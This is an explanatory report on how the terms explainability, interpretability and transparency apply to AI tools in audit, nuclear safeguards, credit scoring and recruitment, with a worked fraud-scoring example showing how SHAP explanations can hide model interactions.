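# What explainability, interpretability and transparency mean for AI systems in high-stakes reporting

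## What is high-stakes reporting, and what do the three words mean in it?

High-stakes reporting means preparing or checking reports that other people rely on to make decisions with serious consequences. One example is an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts, which investors rely on in part when deciding whether to put money in or take it out. Other examples are a doctor's written findings on a scan and the conclusion that a state's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. Readers usually cannot redo the work, so they depend on the people who did it and on whoever checks them.

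AI tools now do part of that work. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, reports in its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) that its inspectors increasingly come across tools that score transactions or match evidence automatically. They saw little generative AI, the kind that writes text, on the audits they inspected over the past year. In nuclear safeguards, Euratom inspectors have to review surveillance video from installations across the EU. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, built a tool that picks out the stretches of footage where something relevant may have happened. The Centre reports in *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) that the tool cuts the events for close human review from 700 in six months to 11. Inspectors therefore rely on the tool to be right about the other 689. The Centre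 states that it still catches everything that matters but gives no figure for missed events.

That reliance is why rules call for such tools to be explainable, interpretable or transparent. Several people handle a report, and which of the three each person needs depends on their role.

### The people behind one report

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) contains an invented example that makes the chain easy to follow. The FRC presents it as one coherent approach, without claiming it is the best. In the example, XYZ LLP audits a listed retailer and has built a tool to look for fraud in the retailer's journals (the individual entries in its ledger). The tool picks out entries that are unusual compared with the rest.

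The developers see most of the tool. They choose the model, test it on a mix of real and synthetic data, and set the score above which a journal counts as high risk and someone must follow it up. But they do not see the particular audit. The tool needs complete and accurate ledger data, and only the audit team can check whether this retailer's ledger is good enough.

If the firm buys the tool instead, it can see less of how the tool was built and how it works. The FRC accepts that a supplier may not hand over the full development history. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) adds that firms usually cannot obtain the training data of a large language model (the kind that generates text for chatbots), and may be unable to examine the internal logic of components made by other companies. The firm can still use the tool despite these gaps. It can test the outputs more heavily, or get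 an independent assurance opinion, which means relying on someone else's examination of the tool.

The person who prepares the report is, in this case, a member of the audit team. The team sees the ledger data that goes in and the list of high-risk journals that comes out, with the features that contributed most to each journal's selection. In the FRC's example, the tool flags some journals because their values are uncommon for entries with that description posted at that time. The team finds that the values are correct, which is odd, so it checks other journals with the same description that the tool had not flagged. Those turn out to have the wrong description, though the transactions are genuine. Without the reason for the original flags, the team would have had little cause to look there. If the tool runs on a neural network (a model built from many layers of simple calculations), the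 listed features show the team how inputs relate to outputs but not how the model processes them internally.

The audit partner who signs the opinion relies mostly on the team's account of what the tool flagged and why they cleared each item, but is still responsible for the opinion. Hinks (2026), in *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI*, reported the FRC's warning that people will remain accountable for audit quality as the use of AI grows.

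An inspector is someone outside the team that produced a report who has the authority to check the report or the work behind it. In the UK, inspectors of large listed companies' audits work for the FRC. The FRC's *Audit Quality Review (overview)* lists 142 inspected audits for the 2024/25 cycle, 11 of which needed significant improvements. Inspectors select areas of an audit and check whether the evidence was sufficient and the key judgements were appropriate.

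Much of what they can see depends on the audit file. Under the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025), the documentation must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the team did, what it found and how it reached its significant judgements. Spoken explanations are not enough on their own. For an AI tool, the FRC's 2025 guidance suggests briefly recording in the file what the tool does, its version, any configuration changes the team made, and how the team used the outputs. The firm can keep records of the choice of model, the training and most of the testing centrally, so an inspector who read only the audit file would learn little about them.

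The audit file can have other gaps. The team need not keep superseded drafts, and if it ran the tool several times, it may judge that only the final run belongs on file. If an AI tool drafted a working paper or answered a question about the firm's methodology, but did not perform an audit procedure, the file might not record that the tool was used.

An investor sees the signed audit opinion but very little of the work behind it. The inspector's report on an individual audit goes to the audit firm and the chair of the company's audit committee. It is confidential by statute, so the FRC anonymised the findings it published in its *Audit Quality Review*. The FRC does publish commentary on the largest firms, so an investor can learn how one of them is doing in general, but cannot read what an inspector thought of a particular company's audit.

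Differences in what each party can see are sharper when a report concerns a single person. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) examines a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and gives the recruiter a ranked list. The recruiter sees a score for every question, while the candidate sees only the total. Software scores most candidates and human evaluators score a minority, but neither the candidate nor the recruiter can tell from the output whether a person read the answers. The assessment took place before the municipality integrated the tool, so it describes how the system is meant to work, not live decisions.

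Nuclear safeguards involve the same roles, arranged differently. Safeguards rest on information from states, inspections and other relevant information, according to Wagman and Nicula-Golovei's *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*. The inspector checks what a state has declared and also uses the AI tool. In the Euratom case, inspectors also trained the tool. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), much like the FRC, leaves the final judgement to people. Its *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), which summarises a workshop with 30 outside experts, states that AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

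### Models, systems and black boxes

A model is a trained mathematical function that turns an input into an output. In the journal tool, the input is a ledger entry with its date, time, description, value, accounts and the person who posted it, and the output is a measure of how unusual the entry looks. The AI system includes the data, the surrounding software, the interface and the procedures people follow, as well as the model. XYZ LLP's system also includes fixed rules that run beside the model, a threshold that combines the results, and a control in the audit software that blocks outdated versions.

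The distinction matters in practice because a system can go wrong even when its model works properly, and someone who understood the model perfectly could still miss the fault. One of the FRC's 2026 examples is a tool that summarises a company's board minutes. One component splits the minutes into numbered pieces, another supplies pre-written prompts, a language model writes the summary, and an auditor checks it against the minutes. The FRC warns that information can become distorted as it passes from one component to the next, even when each performs as it should.

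Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* gives two reasons people call a model a black box. An observer may have no access to its workings, as when a supplier keeps them secret, or may have full access but not understand them because the model is too complex. An audit firm that builds its own neural network can print out all of its millions of numbers and still not understand how they interact to produce a result. A contract that requires a supplier to disclose a model's workings solves only the problem of access.

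One response to complexity is to build a model simple enough to read. Another is post hoc explanation, in which an analyst studies a model after it has been built. The FRC's example mentions SHAP and LIME, two common techniques for estimating which input features most influenced the output. Faithfulness is how accurately such an estimate reflects what actually caused the output.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as why a particular journal stood out: its value was uncommon for its description. A global explanation describes the model's general behaviour, for instance that posting time counts for more than value across the whole ledger. Local explanations are much easier to produce for a complex model. Mittelstadt notes that a person can grasp an entire model at once only when it is fairly simple, with few features and interactions.

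### Three working senses

With those concepts in place, the three words can each have one job:

- Transparency means that relevant information about an AI system is available to the people who need it. Example: an inspector can obtain the journal tool's version history, test results and known weaknesses.
- Interpretability is how far a person can follow the way the model itself turns inputs into outputs. Example: if a model adds two points for a weekend posting and three for a round sum, an auditor can work out any score by hand.
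- Explainability is how far a given audience can get understandable reasons for what the system did. Example: the audit team can learn which features made a particular journal stand out, even though nobody can trace the calculation.

These definitions were chosen for consistency, and Mittelstadt states that the field has no broadly agreed ones. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, for example, treats interpretability as part of transparency, while the list above separates them. The definition of interpretability used here has some support among practitioners. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 interviewees took the word to mean understanding the model and its inner workings, regardless of any specific output.

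The third sense specifies "a given audience" because the people in the chain behind an audit do not all need the same explanation. A list of influential features may be just what the audit team needs but mean nothing to a shareholder. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of existing definitions, found that they tend to refer instead to a generic "user" or "human".

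### One requirement, three ways to meet it

Suppose an audit firm wants to buy a journal-testing tool and writes into the contract that "the tool must be transparent". One supplier sends a data sheet covering the training data, test results and known limits. A second offers a model of a dozen weighted rules that anyone can read. A third keeps its neural network closed but attaches a reason to every flagged journal. All three can claim in good faith to meet the requirement.

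The firm would get something very different in each case. With only the data sheet, the audit team would not know why the tool picked one journal over another, so it would have no lead like the one that exposed the wrong descriptions in the FRC's example. The dozen readable rules may come without any record of how well they catch fraud or which version ran on last year's audit. Reasons attached to each flag would help the team plan its follow-up, but an inspector could not judge from them whether the firm should have approved the tool.

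The data sheet is probably the easiest of the three to supply, but documents like it may not reach most end-users. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people about generative AI. Only 29% of end-users knew of or had used system cards, which describe a system's make-up, tests and limits, compared with 73% of people who build AI products. 28% of end-users and 53% of builders agreed that current transparency practice reflects their needs very well. The end-users were members of the public who used general tools and were recruited mainly through an online research platform, so the figures do not apply directly to trained auditors. They do suggest that a publicly available document can still mainly serve the people who write such documents.

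Loose wording like this appears in real documents. The IAEA's workshop summary recommends considering "traditional, smaller, and more transparent" models for some tasks, where "transparent" seems to mean simple enough to follow. It also advises maintaining trust "through transparency and accountability", which sounds like openness by the organisation. A developer could therefore cite the summary to justify either a small model with no documentation or a well-documented model that nobody can follow.

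Under Brännström and colleagues' approach, the buyer would start with the questions that each role legitimately needs answered. The audit firm would then replace the single adjective with specific terms: the audit team can see which features counted most for each flagged journal, and an inspector can obtain the test results for the version the team used.

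## How can one AI tool have one of these properties and lack the others?

Even a contract term that specifically requires a reason for every flagged journal secures only one of the three properties. Readers can check this with arithmetic, using a small invented tool.

The tool scores accounting entries for fraud risk, much like the journal tool in the FRC's example, and flags any entry that scores above 32. The score depends only on whether someone posted the entry after hours and whether its value is unusual. The tool could use either of two models. Model N is a neural network. Model P is a points table in which every entry starts at 10, an after-hours posting adds 25 and an unusual value adds 35.

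| Entry | Score from N | Does N flag it? | Score from P | Does P flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | No | 10 | No |
| After hours only | 20 | No | 35 | Yes |
| Unusual value only | 30 | No | 45 | Yes |
| Both | 70 | Yes | 70 | Yes |

Which model is better depends on how fraud shows up in the ledger and how many entries the team can examine. In a ledger with 400 entries whose only warning sign is that they were posted after hours, 80 whose only sign is an unusual value, and 10 with both signs, N flags 10 entries and P flags 490. A team with time to examine 50 would prefer N if fraud in this company usually shows both signs. But if someone is posting normal-looking amounts at midnight, N will miss all of them.

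The audit team does not see this table. It sees the entries that the tool flags, their scores, and whatever reasons come attached.

### How SHAP divides up a score

Suppose the tool flags an entry with both features and the team wants to know why the entry scored 70. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method that divides the gap between this entry's score and a reference score among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. If the reference is an ordinary entry, there are 60 points to divide.

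The division is not obvious, because what a feature adds can depend on what is already there. In Model N, an after-hours posting adds 10 points to an ordinary entry but 40 to one with an unusual value. Shapley's rule goes through every order in which the features could join, notes how much each one adds when its turn comes, and takes the average. Two features can join in two orders, so for Model N the sum is short:

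| Order | After hours adds | Unusual value adds |
|---|---|---|
| After hours joins first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 70 − 20 = 50 |
| Unusual value joins first | 70 − 30 = 40 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Average | **25** | **35** |

In Model P, after hours always adds 25 and unusual value always adds 35, regardless of order. The team therefore receives the same explanation under either model: the entry started at 10, after hours contributed 25, unusual value contributed 35, and the total is 70.

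For a model with n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that excludes i. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S have the entry's own values and the others have their reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this fraction is always one half, which gives the plain average in the table.

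Lundberg and Lee defend this rule by arguing that no other additive explanation has all three of these properties. The shares add up to the model's output. An absent feature gets a share of zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its share does not fall. The rule can take a lot of computation because 20 features form more than a million possible sets, so practical versions of SHAP usually estimate the shares or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

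Using a single ordinary entry as the reference is a simplification. Lundberg and Lee start from the model's average prediction, and *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) lists a fixed reference as one of three common ways to "remove" a feature. The choice changes the numbers a little. If a tenth of entries are after hours and a tenth have unusual values, independently of each other, an average reference gives Model N a starting point of 13.3 and shares of about 23.9 and 32.9. For Model P, the figures are 16, 22.5 and 31.5. The explanations are no longer identical, but a team with only one of the models would have only one explanation and no way to tell which kind of model it came from.

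### What the explanation leaves out

Model N's four scores can be written in the same form as Model P's. N starts at 10, adds 10 for after hours and 20 for unusual value, and adds another 30 only when both are present. Statisticians call this extra 30 an interaction. Shapley's rule has no separate term for interactions, so it splits the 30 equally between the two features, giving 25 (10 + 15) for after hours and 35 (20 + 15) for unusual value.

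Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proved in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that this happens in general. Shapley values divide every interaction evenly among the features involved, so different models can produce the same values. The values for one case therefore don't show whether the features acted separately or together.

An auditor who reads "10 to start with, 25 for after hours" will naturally conclude that an entry with only the after-hours feature scores 35 and would be flagged. That is right under Model P, but under Model N the entry scores 20 and is not flagged. Seeing no such entries on the list, the audit team could then conclude that the ledger contains none, or that the tool checked them and rated them harmless.

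The other problem arises when the team follows up the flagged entry and finds, say, that the after-hours posting was a clock error. According to the explanation, correcting the error should lower the score by 25 points to 45, which is still above the threshold. Model P's score does fall to 45, but Model N's falls by 40 points to 30, which removes the flag. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a similar example in which three features receive equal shares, although changing either of two of them would move the output twice as much as changing the third.

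The shares of 25 and 35 correctly divide the 60 points for one entry. But a local explanation can be correct without showing how the tool handles other entries, including what it will miss.

More explanations of the same kind may not help, because tools tend to explain what they flag. Model N flags only entries with both features, so every explanation the team receives will contain the same two numbers, and averaging them into a global summary would produce 25 and 35 again. An explanation of an unflagged after-hours entry would show that the share for after hours varies, because it would be 10 for that entry. But somebody has to think to ask for that explanation, and the tool has to allow it.

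There are other ways to find out:

- **Ask for interactions separately.** *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes SHAP interaction values, which separate a feature's own effect from its joint effects. For Model N they would show 10, 20 and a joint 30. For Model P they would show 25, 35 and a joint zero. Enouen and Liu point out that interactions among larger groups of features would still blur together.
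- **Try to replace the model with a simpler one.** Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model, one that adds up a separate effect for each feature, on the same data. If it matches the original, SHAP is generally safe to trust there. If it cannot, users should be wary.
- **Run chosen entries through the tool.** Four would be enough here. A tool with 20 yes-or-no features has over a million combinations, so a tester has to decide which ones matter.

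In this example, the replacement test has to compare scores, not just flags. An additive model fitted to N's four scores, with equal weight on each, is 7.5 points out on every one, a sign that N is not additive. But a points table that starts at 10 and adds 10 for after hours and 20 for unusual value gives scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40. With a threshold of 32, it flags exactly the entries that N flags. A firm that compared only the flags would wrongly conclude that N was additive and that its explanations could be taken at face value.

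In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) studied what tools find and miss in real ledgers, but did not look at explanations. They planted five kinds of anomaly and counted how many of each kind reached the top of each detector's list. On the largest ledger, with about 280,000 postings, three detectors each placed an average of 98 planted anomalies in the first 100 postings, but at least 95.8 of the 98 were of one kind, postings to an account nobody had used before. Another detector found only a third as many anomalies, but they were of several kinds.

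An auditor could have had a flawless explanation for each of those 98 hits and still not have learned that the list included very few anomalies of the other four kinds. Gronewald and colleagues could see the gap because they had planted the anomalies themselves. In a live audit nobody knows where the anomalies are, so evidence of such a gap has to come from earlier tests, with results broken down by type of anomaly. Access to those results is a matter of transparency, and improving SHAP will not provide it.

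### Having one property without another

**A transparent model that is hard to interpret.** Suppose the supplier publishes everything about Model N: the code, the training data, the test results and every number inside the network. The tool is then about as transparent as it can be, but Lundberg and Lee wrote that even experts struggle to interpret deep networks. Publication is still very useful, because outsiders can run an after-hours entry through the model and see the score of 20.

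Suppose the supplier uses Model P but keeps its points table secret. The supplier's staff can work out any score in their heads, but the audit firm cannot see how the table assigns points. The table is a black box to the firm only because the firm lacks access, and disclosure would quickly fix that.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, comes close to a real example. In 2022 it offered the public an online score simulator, but Basic Thinking (2022) reported that the formula and most of the weights remained secret, and that the simulator asked about only seven of 17 possible factors. SCHUFA says it uses logistic regression and gradient tree boosting. Logistic regression is essentially a weighted sum, which people inside the company could read much like a points table. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, are considerably harder to read. SCHUFA also says it has disclosed its methods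 to the data protection authority, so a score can be transparent to a regulator but not to the person it describes.

The agency has since become more open. SCHUFA says its new score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of points for twelve criteria, which consumers can add up themselves. It calls this the first completely transparent credit score in the world. That may be an overstatement, since SCHUFA also uses scores that consumers cannot see, according to a report covered in ntv's *Bericht* (2026).

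A tool can be explainable without being interpretable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (Lodhi, 2026) describes a tool for internal auditors that uses an isolation forest, a model that splits the data at random and flags transactions that take few splits to separate from the rest. The model combines 100 trees of these splits, so an auditor can't realistically trace a score by hand. SHAP, a method for explaining model outputs, then shows how much the amount, the hour, the account's recent activity and a change of location contributed to each flag. Five audit and compliance professionals each reviewed explanations for 20 flagged transactions and rated them 4.3 out of 5 on average. They said the explanations gave them the wording they needed to write up findings.

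This is decent evidence, though from very few people, that auditors can get usable reasons from a model they cannot follow, but it doesn't show what the tool misses. Lodhi tested the tool on 10,000 synthetic transactions, and it flagged 88% of the 500 that were deliberately made extreme. The other 60 or so got no explanation, because the tool applies SHAP only to transactions it has flagged. Adding SHAP did not change the detection results, as expected, since SHAP describes a model without altering it.

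**A readable model can be too long for a lay reader.** Lundberg and Lee observe that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. That holds for Model P, which makes the difference between interpretability and explainability easy to overlook. But if developers took a points table with twelve criteria and added a line for every pair and every group of three, the table would have 298 lines. A patient specialist could still trace any score exactly, but an employee who wanted to know why the tool singled out her entry would get nothing useful from a printout.

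Bordt and von Luxburg note that adding interactions to such models makes them harder for people to interpret, so at some length even a specialist can't follow the model, and it stops being interpretable as well. Both properties are matters of degree, and the length at which a model becomes too long to follow depends on the reader.

A short points table can also leave people unable to understand their score. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, examined complaints from March to May 2026 about the new twelve-criterion score. Some people could not work out which factors had lowered their rating, and those who asked SCHUFA sometimes received only general information about the method. The federation chose particularly striking cases, so they do not show how common the problem is, but they do suggest that people wanted more than a way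 to add up their points. One complainant asked what his flat had to do with his finances. A points table can show how much the length of time at an address counts, but someone has to explain in words the evidence for why it should count.

### Which question each property answers

Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, tie interpretability to the question of how a model functions internally and explainability to the question of why it made a particular decision. Put to the entry-scoring tool, with a question for transparency alongside, they come out like this:

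| Property | Question about the tool | Answer with Model N | Answer with Model P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Can an auditor or inspector obtain the threshold, the version history and the test results, including results for entries with only one feature? | Depends on what the supplier releases | Depends on what the supplier releases |
| Interpretability | How does the model get from posting time and value to a score? | Nobody can follow the network's calculation | Start at 10, add 25 for after hours and 35 for an unusual value |
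| Explainability | Why did this entry score 70? | After hours contributed 25 and unusual value 35, on top of 10 | After hours contributed 25 and unusual value 35, on top of 10 |

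## Why do researchers define the three words differently?

Researchers chose their definitions to solve particular problems, and a definition that suits one problem often omits what another needs. Two reasonable definitions can therefore disagree about the same model. If the supplier published everything about Model N, the neural network in the worked example, the model would be transparent in the working sense used so far. Many machine learning researchers would still call it opaque, because nobody can follow how the published numbers produce its output.

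### Interpretability and explainability as synonyms

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain something to people or present it in terms they understand. Because this definition includes explaining, a list of influential features can count as much as a points table that anyone can read.

The problem they wanted to solve was measurement. Some researchers declared a type of model interpretable, such as a short list of rules, and then worked on better versions of it. Others found a system useful and concluded that it must be interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three kinds of test instead:

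- Specialists do their real work with the explanations. Auditors might search a ledger for errors, for example, while researchers check whether the explanations help them find more.
- Ordinary people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation and an input.
- Researchers measure a stand-in, such as the number of rules, without involving people. This makes sense only if earlier tests with people have shown that the stand-in is a good one.

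Because Model N and Model P have identical SHAP explanations, someone using the entry-scoring tool could wrongly assume that they score after-hours entries the same way. The prediction task would expose this error, but the definition would not, because it requires an explanation to be understandable and doesn't mention accuracy.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, also equates interpretability with explainability. He defines both as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and treats giving an explanation as one way to produce that understanding. He complained that AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, so he surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science.

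Miller concludes that explanation is partly a social act. Someone works out the causes, selects a few, and passes them on to another person in light of what that person already believes. A program that only extracts and displays the causes has not necessarily explained anything. People also want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they don't state the alternative, and they rarely want every cause.

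An auditor who asks why the tool flagged an entry may be comparing it with another entry, posted at midday with the same unusual value, that the tool did not flag. Under Model N, the posting time explains the difference, because the midday entry scores only 30 and the threshold is 32. Under Model P, there would be no difference to explain, because the midday entry would score 45 and the tool would flag it too. Miller's kind of question therefore distinguishes two models that had identical SHAP explanations.

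Miller's account is less helpful on whether an explanation is true. He notes that explainers sometimes want to persuade, and that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the aim is to get someone to act in a positive way. Choosing an explanation this way would be a serious fault in an audit file, because an inspector relies on the recorded reason being the real one.

### Interpretability as a property of the model

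Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, sharply distinguishes interpretability from explanation. In her usage, designers make a model interpretable by restricting its form, for instance by keeping it short or making it add up separate effects. An explanation is usually a second model built afterwards to imitate a black box. She argues that if the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so an explanation of a real black box must be wrong somewhere.

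Rudin was worried about decisions such as bail and parole. COMPAS, a proprietary American tool that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 factors. She points out that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error (about 73% if the errors are independent). She reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS.

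COMPAS also shows how an imitation can mislead. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to imitate COMPAS scores, with race as one of its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so an imitation can use race to predict the scores even if COMPAS does not. She would call such a model a summary of predictions rather than an "explanation".

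Her argument is strongest against imitations of a whole model. SHAP's shares describe a single entry and aren't meant to reproduce Model N's other scores. They are not wrong about that entry, though they are incomplete, which can be just as dangerous.

Interpretable models are also less sharply defined than the paper's title suggests. Rudin describes a spectrum whose weaker end includes models constrained only so that their output rises with some feature. A neural network could meet that condition even though nobody could trace its calculation. She says that no single definition of interpretability can suit every field.

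Readable models are also harder to build for some kinds of data. In a 2026 article in *AI & Society*, Savulescu, Babic and Cohen praise simple models where developers can build them, but note that this is difficult for text and images. Rudin agrees that interpretability is much harder to define for images, though she thinks designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. Her case is therefore stronger for a tool that scores ledger entries than for one that summarises board minutes.

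Other researchers make a similar distinction without Rudin's hostility to explanations. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) calls models that are readable by themselves "transparent models". *NEWRON* (2021) summarises the survey's definitions: interpretability is a passive feature of a model, while explainability is active and covers anything that clarifies the model's inner workings. Under these definitions, a supplier could add explainability to an unreadable model in a software update, but would probably have to replace the model to gain interpretability.

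*Explaining Explanations* (2018) applies the word "interpretable" to descriptions of a system. A good explanation must be both interpretable and complete, but these aims conflict. SHAP's two shares for Model N are easy to understand but omit the interaction, while a printout of the network is complete but unreadable. The paper calls it unethical to offer a simplified description to win trust if users cannot understand its limitations. This would apply to the SHAP shares if the audit team did not know that the shares hide interactions.

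### Transparency as one kind of interpretability

Lipton wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) in response to papers that called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He divides interpretability into transparency, which means understanding how a model works, and post hoc interpretability, which means getting other useful information out of a trained model. That information could be a written reason, an image that highlights what mattered, or a similar past case.

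Transparency in Lipton's sense can exist at three levels:

- **Simulatability** concerns the whole model. A person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every step in a reasonable time, as with Model P.
- **Decomposability** concerns the parts. Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A short points table with a line for "factor 7" would fail, although anyone could add up the points.
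- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns training. For a linear model, which is a weighted sum, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. Lipton wrote that nobody could guarantee in advance that deep learning would work on a new problem.

Lipton used these levels to challenge the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with thousands of features is too large for a person to simulate, and one with heavily engineered features is hard to decompose. A compact network could be easier to follow than an unwieldy list of rules.

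Even a weight that looks clear can be misleading. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. This is probably because people at high risk get vaccinated more often, so a model that omits these factors may make the vaccine look harmful.

People have none of the three kinds of transparency. The process that produces their reasons for a decision may differ from the one that produced the decision. An audit partner's written rationale is therefore what Lipton calls a post hoc explanation, and auditors already rely on such explanations from each other.

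Lipton's scheme does not cover who has access to a model. A points table that a supplier keeps secret is still simulatable by anyone who has it, so the model is transparent in his sense even though the audit firm cannot see it. His three levels also do not cover test results and version histories, which an inspector would ask for.

### Transparency or explainability as the broad term

Seven years later, Lipton co-wrote *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), which reverses the relationship between the two words by listing interpretability as one of seven meanings of transparency. Others include telling consumers how a company collects their data and publishing enough for other researchers to reproduce a system's performance.

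Mei and colleagues saw policymakers making vague demands for transparency and engineers responding with solutions that might not address the concern. They propose an ideal in which information is honest, suits the person receiving it, and helps that person understand their own dealings with the system. This ideal includes the public, whom Lipton largely leaves out of his three levels, but it does not specify how much information from a supplier is enough.

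Researchers who study users often make explainability the broad term instead. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* reviewed 100 publications and deliberately included explanations from older technology, such as traditional search engines and phishing warnings. This broad scope suits researchers who want to know whether people understand a system, however it works. According to the survey, many authors use interpretability, understandability and transparency as synonyms for explainability.

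It also describes earlier reviews in which transparency is something users rate in a questionnaire, alongside usefulness and satisfaction. A study can therefore report that an explanation increased transparency when the participants only felt better informed. An inspector would be mistaken to read that finding as evidence of better documentation.

### What practitioners mean

People who build these tools disagree too. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, researchers at the Technical University of Munich contacted 94 experts on explaining models that process language. Fourteen agreed to an interview, and a referral brought the total to 15. The paper lists ten interviewees from industry and five from universities, but its discussion of limitations gives nine and six.

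The interviews took place over Zoom between December 2023 and September 2024. The 15 interviewees received the questions beforehand, including one that asked them to define explainability and interpretability and say how they differ. Seven said people can use the words interchangeably. Ten tied interpretability to a model's internals, and ten tied explainability to its outputs.

Seven and ten add up to more than 15, so at least two people both called the words interchangeable and tied interpretability to internals. Some practitioners evidently use the words loosely but can distinguish them when asked.

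The ten who mentioned internals may not all have meant the same thing. One interviewee gave the example of knowing how a model's weights are updated, which happens during training. An auditor who wants to trace how a finished model turns an input into a score needs different knowledge.

The researchers found that industry practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms than academics. Because the study included so few people, all specialists in language models, it is better evidence of what kinds of disagreement exist than of how common each is. The researchers call for clear, shared definitions, but for simplicity they use "explainability" to cover both words in the rest of their results.

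### New glossaries in 2026

Ten years after Lipton's paper, authors still begin by writing their own definitions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) largely follows Rudin. Its glossary defines explainable AI as using a second, approximate model or a measure of feature importance to explain a black box. It defines interpretable AI as a "glass box" that developers and specialists can understand directly, with transparency as its defining feature. These definitions are provisional and intended only for that paper.

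Afroogh and colleagues want the field to spend less effort explaining black boxes and more on having experts verify what AI systems produce. Their definitions make that conclusion easier to reach. Under their glossary, a model with a completely faithful explanation counts as interpretable rather than as a black box, so by definition nobody can offer a faithfully explained black box as a counterexample.

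*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) includes a glossary of seven terms for software that analyses tissue samples, written so that doctors and regulators would know what evidence each claim about a model requires. It defines transparency as disclosing enough for others to scrutinise, reproduce, monitor and govern the system. It defines interpretability as a pathologist's ability to understand the model's reasoning from its structure or ordinary output, without an added explanation.

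The phrase "ordinary output" means that a complex network that outlines cell nuclei can count as interpretable, because a pathologist can compare the outlines with the tissue. Under Afroogh and colleagues' glossary, the same network would normally be a black box, because nobody can follow how it draws the outlines.

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, sorts earlier work into three positions. Some authors hold that a model with transparent workings can explain itself. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but some interpretable models do not give valid explanations. The rest treat the words as synonyms. Zhong also gives another pair of definitions: interpretability is how far an observer can draw a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability is the capacity to build and communicate an account of it.

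This suits Zhong's aim of tracing how evidence passes from an analyst to the person who receives an explanation. But the "something" can be an event, a model or an account, so an auditor could find a SHAP explanation highly interpretable but be unable to read the model behind it. A contract that asked only for "interpretability" would not specify whether the supplier had to provide an interpretable model or an interpretable explanation.

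The table applies three of the definitions of transparency to the entry-scoring tool.

| Source | What transparency requires | Model N with everything published | Model P with a secret points table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | People can understand how the model works | Not transparent | Transparent to anyone who has the table |
| Afroogh and colleagues | The model's logic is fully visible and people can understand it | Not transparent | Not transparent to the audit firm |
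| Innani and colleagues | The supplier discloses enough for others to scrutinise and govern the system | Transparent | Not transparent |

Some definitions differ because authors change them when they borrow them. Innani and colleagues credit Lipton, among others, with treating transparency as a matter of systems and governance, although his paper is about understanding a model's mechanism. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) takes "algorithmic transparency" from earlier frameworks, including Lipton's, but applies it to the mathematical process from input to output. A published Model N could be algorithmically transparent in that sense, since anyone can inspect its arithmetic, but not in Lipton's sense, which concerns training.

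Papers also credit the researchers Biran and Cotton with different definitions of interpretability. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI-assisted decision making, quotes them as calling systems interpretable if people can understand their operations. Miller credits them with the definition about understanding the cause of a decision. An auditor could know what caused one flag without understanding how the tool operates, so two papers that cite the same researchers may mean different things by "interpretability".

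### Krishnan's case against asking for interpretability

The philosopher Maya Krishnan thinks better definitions are the wrong goal. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that interpretability and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Without an adequate account of interpretability, nobody can judge whether a technical feature, such as a limit on the number of rules, captures it.

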